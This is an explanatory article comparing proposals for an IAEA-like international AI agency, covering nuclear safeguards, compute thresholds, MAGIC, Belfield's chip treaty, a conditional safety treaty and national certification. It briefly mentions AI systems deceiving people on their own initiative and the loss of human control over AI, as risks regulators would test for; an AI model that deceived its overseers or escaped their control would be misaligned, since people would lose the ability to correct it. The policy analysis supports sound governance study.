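# Proposals to limit a global AI agency to verifying catastrophic risks

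## The nuclear division of labour and the AI proposals modelled on it

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have an international body check only that the most powerful AI systems, and the largest computing projects behind them, stay within agreed limits on catastrophic risk. This is the risk of very large-scale harm, such as from mass-casualty weapons, crippling cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI. National regulators would keep responsibility for ordinary safety, which covers faulty products, bias, privacy breaches, consumer harm and what chatbots may say. OpenAI published an early version of the idea in 2023, and other writers have since developed it into treaty designs.

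The narrow job is security verification, in which an outside body checks whether states or developers keep to the limits they accepted. It differs from information security, which protects computers and data against intruders.

The proposals are modelled on the governance of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, verifies that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs, while each state licenses and polices its own reactors. International inspectors may count the fuel in a power station, but the national regulator decides whether the station may run. The IAEA also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, which a body limited to verification would not do.

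### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material declared for peaceful use stays in peaceful use. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every party without nuclear weapons must accept them on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the template for the resulting agreements. Inspectors work for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that no material goes to nuclear explosives. They may ask only for the minimum information they need, must protect commercial secrets, and cannot be posted to a country without its consent.

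Each government first sets up a national system that divides its nuclear plants into zones, measures the nuclear material entering and leaving each zone, and reports the totals to the IAEA along with the design of the plants. Inspectors then check those reports by counting and weighing items, taking samples, attaching seals to containers and reviewing camera footage.

The central calculation compares the stock measured in a zone with the amount the zone should hold, which is its opening stock plus receipts minus shipments. The difference is the "material unaccounted for". A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should hold 90 kg. If inspectors find 89 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The gap need not mean theft, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore reports it with its margin of accuracy. In a plant that handles 800 kg a year,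 even a one per cent error comes to 8 kg.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is eight kilograms. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure for uranium depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Uranium enriched above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched. The IAEA also estimates in the glossary how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. Inspectors' target times for detecting a diversion come from the 2001 edition, in which the IAEA allowed longer for states where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

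| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, fresh | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
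| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These numbers make "diversion" specific enough for inspectors to plan for. For example, the IAEA last reported that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. That matches the warning by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

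The numbers are also disputed, and money and politics help to set them even though physics provides the scale. For the most dangerous material, the detection target is longer than the estimated time to make weapon parts, so a state with everything else ready could finish them before the next scheduled check. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. He argues that adopting that figure would require inspections about twice as often, which makes any change a political fight over an underfunded budget. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, repeats an earlier call to cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would bring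 plutonium down to roughly 1 kg.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and drew conclusions for 175 of them; the other 15 still had an outdated form of agreement for states with very little nuclear material. The IAEA can reach its strongest finding, that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only for states that have also accepted a later protocol giving inspectors wider access. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states have that finding.

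### What happens when inspectors cannot verify

The IAEA can punish a country only through measures within its own organisation, but its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can report the country to the United Nations Security Council. Under the 1972 template, the board can do this without proof that the country is building a bomb, if the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. A country that shuts out inspectors can therefore still be reported.

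In September 2026 the board used this power against Iran for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The board cited Iran's failure to cooperate in an investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran has also kept inspectors away from the facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, but Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto Security Council action.

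Iran's previous referral, in 2006, ended differently. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By November 2026 Iran was telling the agency that it could not discuss monitoring under military threat, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). A verification body can report a problem, but any response depends on the great powers.

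The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are largely outside the inspections. Article III does not require them to accept safeguards, but it forbids them to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover that material. Each has voluntarily offered a list of sites from which the IAEA may choose what to inspect. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the finding for these five covers only material in the selected facilities.

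### Why reactor safety stayed national

Reactor safety follows different rules. The IAEA's Statute lets it write safety standards, but outside projects it supports or supervises, it applies them to a state's nuclear activities only if that state asks. The main treaty is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chornobyl. The preamble, in the text that the Nuclear Threat Initiative publishes, places responsibility for safety on the state with jurisdiction over the installation.

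The convention's main instrument is peer review. According to the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, each of the 98 parties writes a national report on its civil nuclear power plants, the others send written questions, and delegations discuss the answers at a meeting that should take place at least every three years. The meeting ends with a public summary of common problems. No inspectors check the reports, and a poor review carries no penalty. NTI notes that the treaty has no verification provisions and relies on a common interest in safer plants. The IAEA maintains that the reviews have improved safety, but it cites self-assessment, shared practice and public trust rather than accident rates.

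The difference between the nuclear safety and safeguards regimes is better explained by governments' motives than by whether the harm crosses borders. The Convention on Nuclear Safety recognises in its preamble that accidents can affect other countries. But a government normally wants its own reactors to be safe, so its neighbours can mostly rely on advice and peer pressure. It may well want a nuclear weapon, so its neighbours want inspections to check that it isn't building one. Catastrophic AI risk involves both problems, since a state might deliberately seek a dangerous capability or lose control of a system it meant to keep safe.

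### Compute, thresholds and tests

An AI inspectorate would need something to count. Developers train a large AI model by running vast amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, known as weights, until the results improve. Compute is the computing power used to train a model or to run it afterwards. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ steps a second would carry out about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

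A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which special rules or inspection apply. If a treaty set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the run in this example would fall just below it. Such thresholds are meant to cover developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, without burdening everyone else.

Compute measures the effort that goes into a model, so testers use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether the model can do something that could cause catastrophic harm. They might ask it to break into a simulated company network, or to find the faults in a laboratory procedure for growing a dangerous virus, and compare its performance with that of skilled people. They often switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse, so that they can see what the model is able to do. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability,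 but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, since a better-prepared tester might have drawn it out. Government bodies known as AI safety institutes do much of this work, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Of these possible objects of inspection, compute is most like fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that fuel a bomb. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why. Frontier models cannot do without compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, a millionfold rise. Large projects need data centres that are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a government can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Compute can be quantified, as plutonium can in kilograms. The supply is also concentrated, since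 one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

The board describes a reporting scheme that resembles nuclear declarations. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the computers would confirm the notice before granting access. The scheme would not examine the model. The board judges that current methods for looking inside a model are too weak to prove much about it to another party. It also warns that developers could rent computers in another country, and that expert estimates for building verification into the chips range from two years' work to impossible.

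The comparison weakens further because eight kilograms of plutonium is a possible bomb whoever owns it, while a very large training run may produce a model that poses no serious danger. An AI threshold can therefore identify systems to examine, but someone must still test them to find out whether they are dangerous.

### Where the likeness ends

Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a vault leaves less in it. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so an inventory would not show the theft. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) expect that others may copy private systems against their makers' wishes, and point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it. Inspectors who monitor large data centres could notice a dangerous model being trained and still miss its spread.

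Private companies also lead AI development, as Trager and colleagues stress, whereas IAEA agreements bind states and reach companies through them. An AI inspector might have to examine a developer's code and methods, which may be its most valuable secret, and might learn from them how to build the system. Weighing plutonium does not teach an inspector how to make it. Trager and colleagues warn that states could try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain technology from leading laboratories.

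The treaty's bargain would have to change as well. Nuclear inspections fall most heavily on states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the countries furthest ahead in AI. These are above all the United States and China, which accept nuclear safeguards only on their own terms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the IAEA among the precedents for an AI governance organisation, but describes adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides as highly difficult.

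These differences have led to rival designs. In the inspectorate model, the international body itself inspects developers or computing sites. Under jurisdictional certification, which Trager and colleagues propose, the body checks countries' regulatory systems, and those countries check companies. This limits whom the body inspects more than which harms it covers, since the standards could extend to algorithmic bias. Other writers want a wider mandate or no central body.

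| Position | What the body checks | Whom it inspects | What is left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate model (OpenAI, later treaty designs) | Limits on catastrophic risk for the most powerful systems and largest computing projects | Developers and computing sites | Ordinary safety |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Whether national regulation meets minimum international standards | Governments and their regulators | Licensing and inspecting companies, and restricting trade with uncertified countries |
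| Wider mandate | Catastrophic risk and other harms, sometimes with a duty to share the benefits of AI | Governments, developers or both, depending on the proposal | Matters outside the common rules |
| No central body | Nothing | No one | All regulation, with voluntary cooperation between states |

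## An international inspectorate for the most powerful systems only

The best-known version of the inspectorate model is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a post published on 22 May 2023 by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They define superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

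The founders proposed three ways to manage this. The leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much the most advanced systems improve each year. An international authority, "something like an IAEA", should oversee the most powerful projects and back any such limit. Researchers should also work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the founders called an open question. Later writers mostly took up the proposal for an international authority.

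### The trigger and the powers in OpenAI's post

The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of "capability (or resources like compute)". The founders give no figure and leave open which of the two measures counts. Inspectors can estimate compute before a training run starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run, so a compute threshold would bring them in early, but they would have to predict what the system will be able to do. Nobody can measure a capability until there is at least a part-trained model to test, and by then the dangerous ability may already exist. The founders based their hopes of making the scheme work on tracking compute and energy use, which they thought could go a long way.

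Above the threshold, the authority could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers comply with safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a company deploys a system and set its level of security. The founders end the list with "etc.", so they did not mean it to be complete.

If a company planned a training run above the threshold, inspectors might examine the data centre and the model, and auditors might examine the company's procedures. Testers would then check the finished system against the standards. If it failed, the authority could restrict it to a small group of users, or require better protection for the weights before the company continued.

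The IAEA has no such power over nuclear plants, which national regulators oversee. The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed would both inspect and regulate the systems it covered, so "verification" understates their proposal. It would be limited in which systems and risks it covered.

The founders wanted the agency to focus on existential risk, which usually means a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. This is narrower than catastrophic risk. A biological attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it, so on a literal reading the model that helped the attackers might fall outside the agency's remit. The founders do not discuss such cases. Later writers mostly define the remit broadly enough to include them.

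The founders would leave other issues to individual countries, and their one example is "defining what an AI should be allowed to say". Two governments could then impose opposite content rules on the same model while accepting the same inspectors. In the same post, the founders also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on "the bounds and defaults for AI systems", with users free to adjust a system's behaviour inside those bounds. This is in tension with leaving speech rules to countries, because a worldwide decision on defaults would settle some of what AI systems may say. The founders do not assign that decision to the agency, and they admit they did not know how to design the process.

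They expected to reach the international authority in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the requirements an agency might one day impose, and individual countries would then put them into law. A later blueprint, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, stays at the national stage, with CAISI as the main US institution for frontier AI safety.

### Why the founders wanted a narrow body

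Under the heading "What's not in scope", the founders argue that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits, which they call burdensome. Open-source projects publish their software for anyone to use and often have little money, so an audit that a large company could easily afford could force one to shut down.

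They also argue that the AI systems of 2023 carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that society's usual ways of dealing with such risks seemed appropriate. Superintelligence, they say, would have power beyond any technology yet created, and applying similar standards to far less powerful systems would "water down the focus" on superintelligence.

The argument from focus is the most durable of these, because it does not depend on any view of the systems of 2023. An inspectorate has a limited number of experts, and the time they spend checking harmless models leaves less for dangerous ones. The claim about proportion was a judgement on the products of the day, including OpenAI's own, and the company had a commercial interest in it. OpenAI would also have been among the first companies inspected, since it was trying to build the systems that the authority would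 cover.

The founders considered stopping superintelligence altogether but rejected the idea because they thought the benefits were too great, the cost of building it fell every year, and the number of developers was growing fast. A ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Their inspectorate would therefore supervise a technology they expected someone to build anyway. Others accepted the comparison with the IAEA but not that conclusion.

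### MAGIC: two thresholds and three bands

Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, offered a stricter plan in a paper in October 2023, just before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a later-dated copy of that paper, proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation allowed to build the most powerful AI. Its researchers would have security clearances and work in a closed facility on an isolated network. They would study how to control such systems before anyone tried to use them.

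MAGIC would set two compute thresholds. Developers below the "danger threshold" would carry on as they do now, outside MAGIC's authority. Between the danger threshold and the higher "moratorium threshold", a company could go ahead only after convincing a regulator, normally a national one certified by MAGIC, that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Only MAGIC could develop AI above the moratorium threshold.

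Miotti sets the initial moratorium threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT, but gives no figure for the danger threshold. The examples below use 10²¹ FLOP as an illustrative danger threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that number as the threshold for regulation in a separate draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil. The three imaginary training runs all use chips that perform 10¹⁵ steps a second.

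| Training run | Compute | Band | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 chips for 1 day | About 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Below the danger threshold (illustrative: 10²¹) | The developer |
| 100 chips for 30 days | About 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Between the thresholds | A regulator that MAGIC has certified |
| 10,000 chips for 100 days | About 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above the moratorium threshold (10²⁴) | MAGIC alone |

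The smallest run might be a hospital training a program to find tumours in scans. The hospital would not need to notify MAGIC or show it any evidence. If the program worked badly for some groups of patients, national law on medical devices or discrimination would still apply. Miotti gives cancer detection as an example of the large majority of AI research that the plan would leave alone.

The company behind the middle run would have to show a certified regulator that its system was safe. Miotti's examples of evidence include proof that the company understands how the system reaches its conclusions, and a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative. The company might also have to show that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost more than, say, $100,000. If the regulator agreed, the run could start. With the same 100 chips, the company would reach 10²⁴ FLOP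 on the 116th day and would have to stop there.

The largest run is 86 times the moratorium threshold. The regulator has no power to approve it, whatever evidence of safety the company presents. MAGIC could carry out a run of that size itself once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it would be safe.

The middle band may be narrower in practice than it looks. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to prove safety in the sense the plan requires. A regulator who applied the test strictly would therefore reject every application, in effect prohibiting the middle band too. Scholefield and colleagues note that regulators could fall back on broader risk assessments, which would let some projects through on much weaker evidence than the plan calls for.

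Miotti puts the burden of proof on companies because he saw voluntary commitments, the first stage of OpenAI's plan, as weak. AI companies had begun to publish policies under which they test their models for dangerous capabilities and respond to the results. Miotti objects that such a policy treats a model as safe until a test shows otherwise. It also lets a company drop its commitments if it decides that a competitor is taking worse risks.

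MAGIC would have wide powers over the few systems it covered. It would update the thresholds as developers learned to get more from the same compute. A moratorium threshold set too high would let companies build AGI outside MAGIC, while one set too low would hold back safe work (Miotti's paper swaps these two effects). MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system, which Miotti calls a kill switch, for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Governments would run drills, such as arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. MAGIC would also be responsible for spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world, which is well outside verification.

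States that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions, while members would gain access to MAGIC's expertise. Miotti imagined that one major country would cap compute at home and then draft the treaty, and most of the leading AI powers would sign within a year of the summit. No treaty had been signed by November 2024, when that year ended.

### Belfield's agency and its chip treaty

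In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, starts from the national rules that governments were already writing and describes four institutions that could grow out of one another over years or decades. They would cover only frontier AI, which at the time meant training runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times Miotti's moratorium threshold.

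National regulation would come first. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, and later submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. Governments would check how well companies protect their models, audit large data centres, and test systems before release. A company that refused to comply could not acquire enough advanced chips for frontier training.

The second institution, an International AI Agency, would align these national systems and check that governments apply them. Belfield would have it set standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to the benefits of AI. He takes the last task from the IAEA's mandate. His agency would therefore cover a narrow range of systems but do more than verification.

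Belfield calls the agency's standards "safeguards", but they would cover how developers assess risk and test models, and how well they guard them, which is closer to reactor safety than to counting nuclear material. In the nuclear field, states have never accepted compulsory international safety inspections.

The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency leverage. Belfield models it on the export rule in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that had not complied with the agency's standards. If a Gulf state wanted 100,000 such chips for a new data centre, the exporting countries would first check whether the agency had found the state's regulation adequate. If it had not, they would delay the sale until the state had corrected the problems.

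The threat of cutting off chip supplies could work because chips go out of date quickly. A country can store plutonium for decades, but a company that stockpiles chips soon falls behind competitors who buy new ones. Few countries would need to agree, since the leading suppliers are in the United States and its partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The restriction would also leave nearly all electronics unaffected. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in an earlier paper that the most advanced AI chips make up about one in 400,000 of all chips.

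Members would still have to know where the chips were. Belfield suggests giving each chip a unique identity in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A chip's replies to an inspector's computer could also help to prove its location. The computer sends a coded question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that a smuggler has moved thousands of kilometres further away cannot answer in time.

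Belfield accepts that such an agreement would encourage smuggling, and that countries outside it might resent it as they resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. China might see it as a hostile act, although he argues that US export controls already cut China off and that the agreement would at least offer it a way back in. His fourth institution is a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training at heavily secured sites. Like MAGIC, it would put the most dangerous work into one project, but the project would belong to an alliance.

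### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

After reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a treaty in March 2025 that would let development above a compute threshold continue only if the risk stayed acceptable. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. They or other public bodies would test each model above it during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that the developer paused.

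Accredited private firms could check developers' security and risk management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to know who their customers are and report how much those customers use. An international institution might inspect data centres, which the proposal recommends to reduce suspicion between states. Enforcement would stay with governments. Scholefield and colleagues, unlike Miotti, would not exempt an international laboratory. Their treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it must include the United States and China to be effective.

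This gives the international level less authority than it first seems to. Scholefield and colleagues describe a network of institutes that could pause development, but the institutes are national bodies. The treaty as outlined has no rule for resolving disagreements between them, such as when a Chinese institute clears a Chinese model and the American one objects. The paper also cites the observation that an institute may be able to test closely only models developed in its own country, because the work requires security clearances and deep access. The other institutes would then have to accept its results.

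The range of harms is also looser than in OpenAI's post. The institutes would have to be satisfied that a model poses no unacceptable risk from loss of control, "other malfunction risks" or malicious use. Scholefield and colleagues leave out effects on jobs, the environment and global inequality, but their definition of malfunction includes unreliability and bias, which are ordinary safety issues. On the wording alone, an institute could call for a pause because a model was biased.

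In the most recent of these proposals, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly argue that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Like OpenAI's, their constraints would apply to both development and deployment. The other four designs divide the work between the international and national levels as follows.

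| Design | Systems covered | International level | National level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | Projects above a capability or compute threshold, with no figure | Inspects, audits and tests; restricts deployment; sets security levels | What an AI may say; other issues that are not existential |
| MAGIC | Two compute thresholds, the upper one at 10²⁴ FLOP | Sets thresholds and acceptable risk; certifies regulators; alone develops AI above the upper threshold | Certified regulators judge projects in the middle band |
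| Belfield | Frontier training runs, about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 | Sets standards; monitors compliance; promotes access; its findings govern chip exports | Assesses risks, approves training runs and controls release |
| Conditional treaty | Models above a compute threshold that the institutes set | A network of national institutes judges risk; an international body may inspect sites | Enforces pauses; regulates cloud companies |

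Only the first two designs let the international body itself block a company's project. In Belfield's scheme and the conditional treaty, a government must block it, and if the government refuses, other countries have to rely on chip exports or diplomatic pressure.

### Few sites to watch

Supporters of an inspectorate argue that the job is small enough to do. The textbook chapter *International Governance* quotes Altman proposing that any group of linked computers above an extremely high threshold should face "the equivalent of international weapons inspectors", and guessing that there were "maybe five in the world". He added that the heads of state he met on a world tour almost universally supported the idea, though this is his own account of private meetings. The chapter also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on the possibility of an IAEA equivalent that "actually audits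 these things".

Belfield expects international rules to concern five to ten of the world's biggest companies. If past growth continued, a frontier run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. The computing infrastructure would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. No university or start-up could afford it, and it would be hard to hide. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

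This is also his answer to critics who say that inspectors cannot police software as they police uranium. A finished model is an intangible file, he says, but training it is a physical, expensive process, so inspectors should concentrate on the training. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, relies on the same fact to support hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI systems. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, he argues, governments could verify and enforce the caps through the existing supply chain.

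The number of sites depends heavily on the threshold. With chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer training for 100 days needs about 11,600 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching Miotti's 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 116, which would fit in some 15 ordinary servers in a single room. Many companies, universities and government laboratories could own a cluster that size. An inspectorate with Belfield's threshold could list every site, but one with Miotti's would have to find out who owned modest amounts of hardware all over the world.

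A higher threshold makes an inspectorate's job easier but leaves out more of the systems that might be dangerous. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 20 times Miotti's moratorium threshold and a fifth of Belfield's. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The claim that there are few sites to watch applies only at the upper end of this range or above it. A fixed threshold may also become less meaningful as training methods improve. Belfield says that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites broke the link between capability and huge data centres.

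### Little intrusion

Developers and states fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

His agency would therefore begin with methods that require no site visits. Its staff would check that companies had published the safety policies they had promised, and compare those policies with national law and with the findings of independent testers. Remote monitoring would come next. In one scheme, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors would enter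 data centres only at the last stage and only at the largest sites, perhaps just to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on a random sample of chips.

Frontier training also happens rarely. Belfield expected each company to carry out one or two such runs a year, with a big jump in capability every year or two. Inspectors would therefore have a few large events to follow, and companies would have little paperwork, with none for smaller developers.

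Such light methods can show that nobody is training a large model in secret, but not whether a declared model is dangerous, because that requires testing the model itself, sometimes with access to its weights. OpenAI's authority would test for compliance with safety standards, so it would need much more access than Belfield's inspectors would have. The conditional treaty would give the close testing to public bodies such as the safety institutes, while an international institution might only inspect sites. Companies would then have less to fear from foreign inspectors, but foreign governments would have to take more on trust.

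### Agreement only where interests overlap

Governments disagree about free speech, privacy and consumer protection, and supporters of a narrow agency do not want an agreement on catastrophic risks to wait until those disputes are settled. OpenAI's proposal excludes rules on what an AI may say, so a government that censors its press and one whose constitution protects speech could both sign. Aguirre expects lasting international agreements to rest on self-interest and common interest, "just as controlling nuclear weapon proliferation does now".

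Belfield makes a similar point against critics who say governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they once did about nuclear weapons. He sees remarkable agreement among the leading states that frontier AI could threaten national security, but concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus about the next generations of models. He proposes testing first, because results from safety institutes would give governments shared evidence to debate.

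The hardest case is the rivalry between the United States and China. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each country. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, shows the conditions under which such a claim holds.

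In a simple version with invented scores, each country gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing alone scores less than mutual restraint because each country fears that an uncontrolled system would hurt the country that built it as well as its rival. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is more than one half. An inspectorate helps by giving each country good reason to trust that the other will hold back.

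If racing alone is instead worth 4 points, because a country expects the winner to dominate the world safely, then racing is worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than the 3p from holding back. Each country would race even if it were certain that the other was holding back, so better inspection alone would not change its decision. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 1 point although both would prefer 3. To escape it, the countries would need some penalty for racing, such as the loss of chip supplies or the prospect that the other side would detect the breach and start racing too.

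The case for a narrow inspectorate between rivals is therefore strongest if their leaders fear losing control of AI more than they value winning. Belfield doubts that the two countries will join the same body soon. He thinks one organisation that included all the leading AI states would reduce the temptation to cut corners, but he expects hostility between the two governments, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage to obstruct it. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Such an agency could check companies in friendly countries but would have no inspectors in China, the country its members worry about most.

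## Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

An inspectorate works only if governments let foreign officials examine their most valuable companies. In August 2023 Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and eleven co-authors proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would avoid this requirement by checking governments and leaving each government to check the AI companies on its own territory. Countries that failed the check would lose access to other countries' markets for AI products.

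The name IAIO had already appeared in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which proposed an organisation that would start as a forum for policy debate and might later take on regulation. The paper argued that an organisation with binding powers would suit the problem better, but that governments would probably resist handing over authority on so sensitive a subject. The 2023 plan leaves that authority with national governments. The IAIO would issue certificates, and each member would enforce them through its own trade laws.

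### From minimum standards to a certificate

Governments would first agree on minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and national regulators, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. Each government could set stricter rules at home. The European Union, for example, has shown more concern for privacy than the United States and could continue to do so. The common standards would cover only risks on which governments agreed. Trager and colleagues thought governments' interests already overlapped most on threats to public safety.

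Each government would then write the standards into its own law and have a regulator enforce them. IAIO auditors would check whether the law matched the standards and whether the regulator could enforce it. Suppose a country requires safety tests before any company releases a frontier model, but its regulator has three employees, none of whom can run such a test. The country should not receive a certificate, even though its law matches the standards, because its regulator cannot enforce that law.

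The IAIO would also help countries that did not meet the standards, as the UN's aviation agency already does. After that agency audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there.

Some countries could not afford an expert regulator. The IAIO could offer to monitor companies for them, as a paid or subsidised service might. It would do the technical work, while the home government would still impose any penalties. Several countries would then share the cost of one group of experts. Outsiders might also find these inspections more convincing than a country's own. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency to a lift inspection company, whose notice carries more weight than one saying that the owner of the house did the inspection.

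In a country that accepted this offer, the IAIO would look much like an inspectorate, except that the country would have invited it. The countries with the leading AI companies would be the least likely to invite it.

### Three licences

The standards could take many forms. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which every certified country would have to run three kinds of licensing.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
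|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone who develops or deploys a model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP | Describe the training method, data and hardware in advance; assess the risks or have a third party do so; protect the weights from copying |
| Company | Firms that train models with more than a set amount of compute | Show that systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; document past compliance |
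| Data centre | Operators with more than, for example, 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for every chip bought; refuse unlicensed customers and projects; report customers who train frontier models |

The threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same as in Miotti's proposed moratorium, but here a company could go beyond it with a licence. Governments would adjust the figure as training methods improved. They would also need new liability laws, since Trager and colleagues doubt that existing American law would let many victims of AI harm bring a case.

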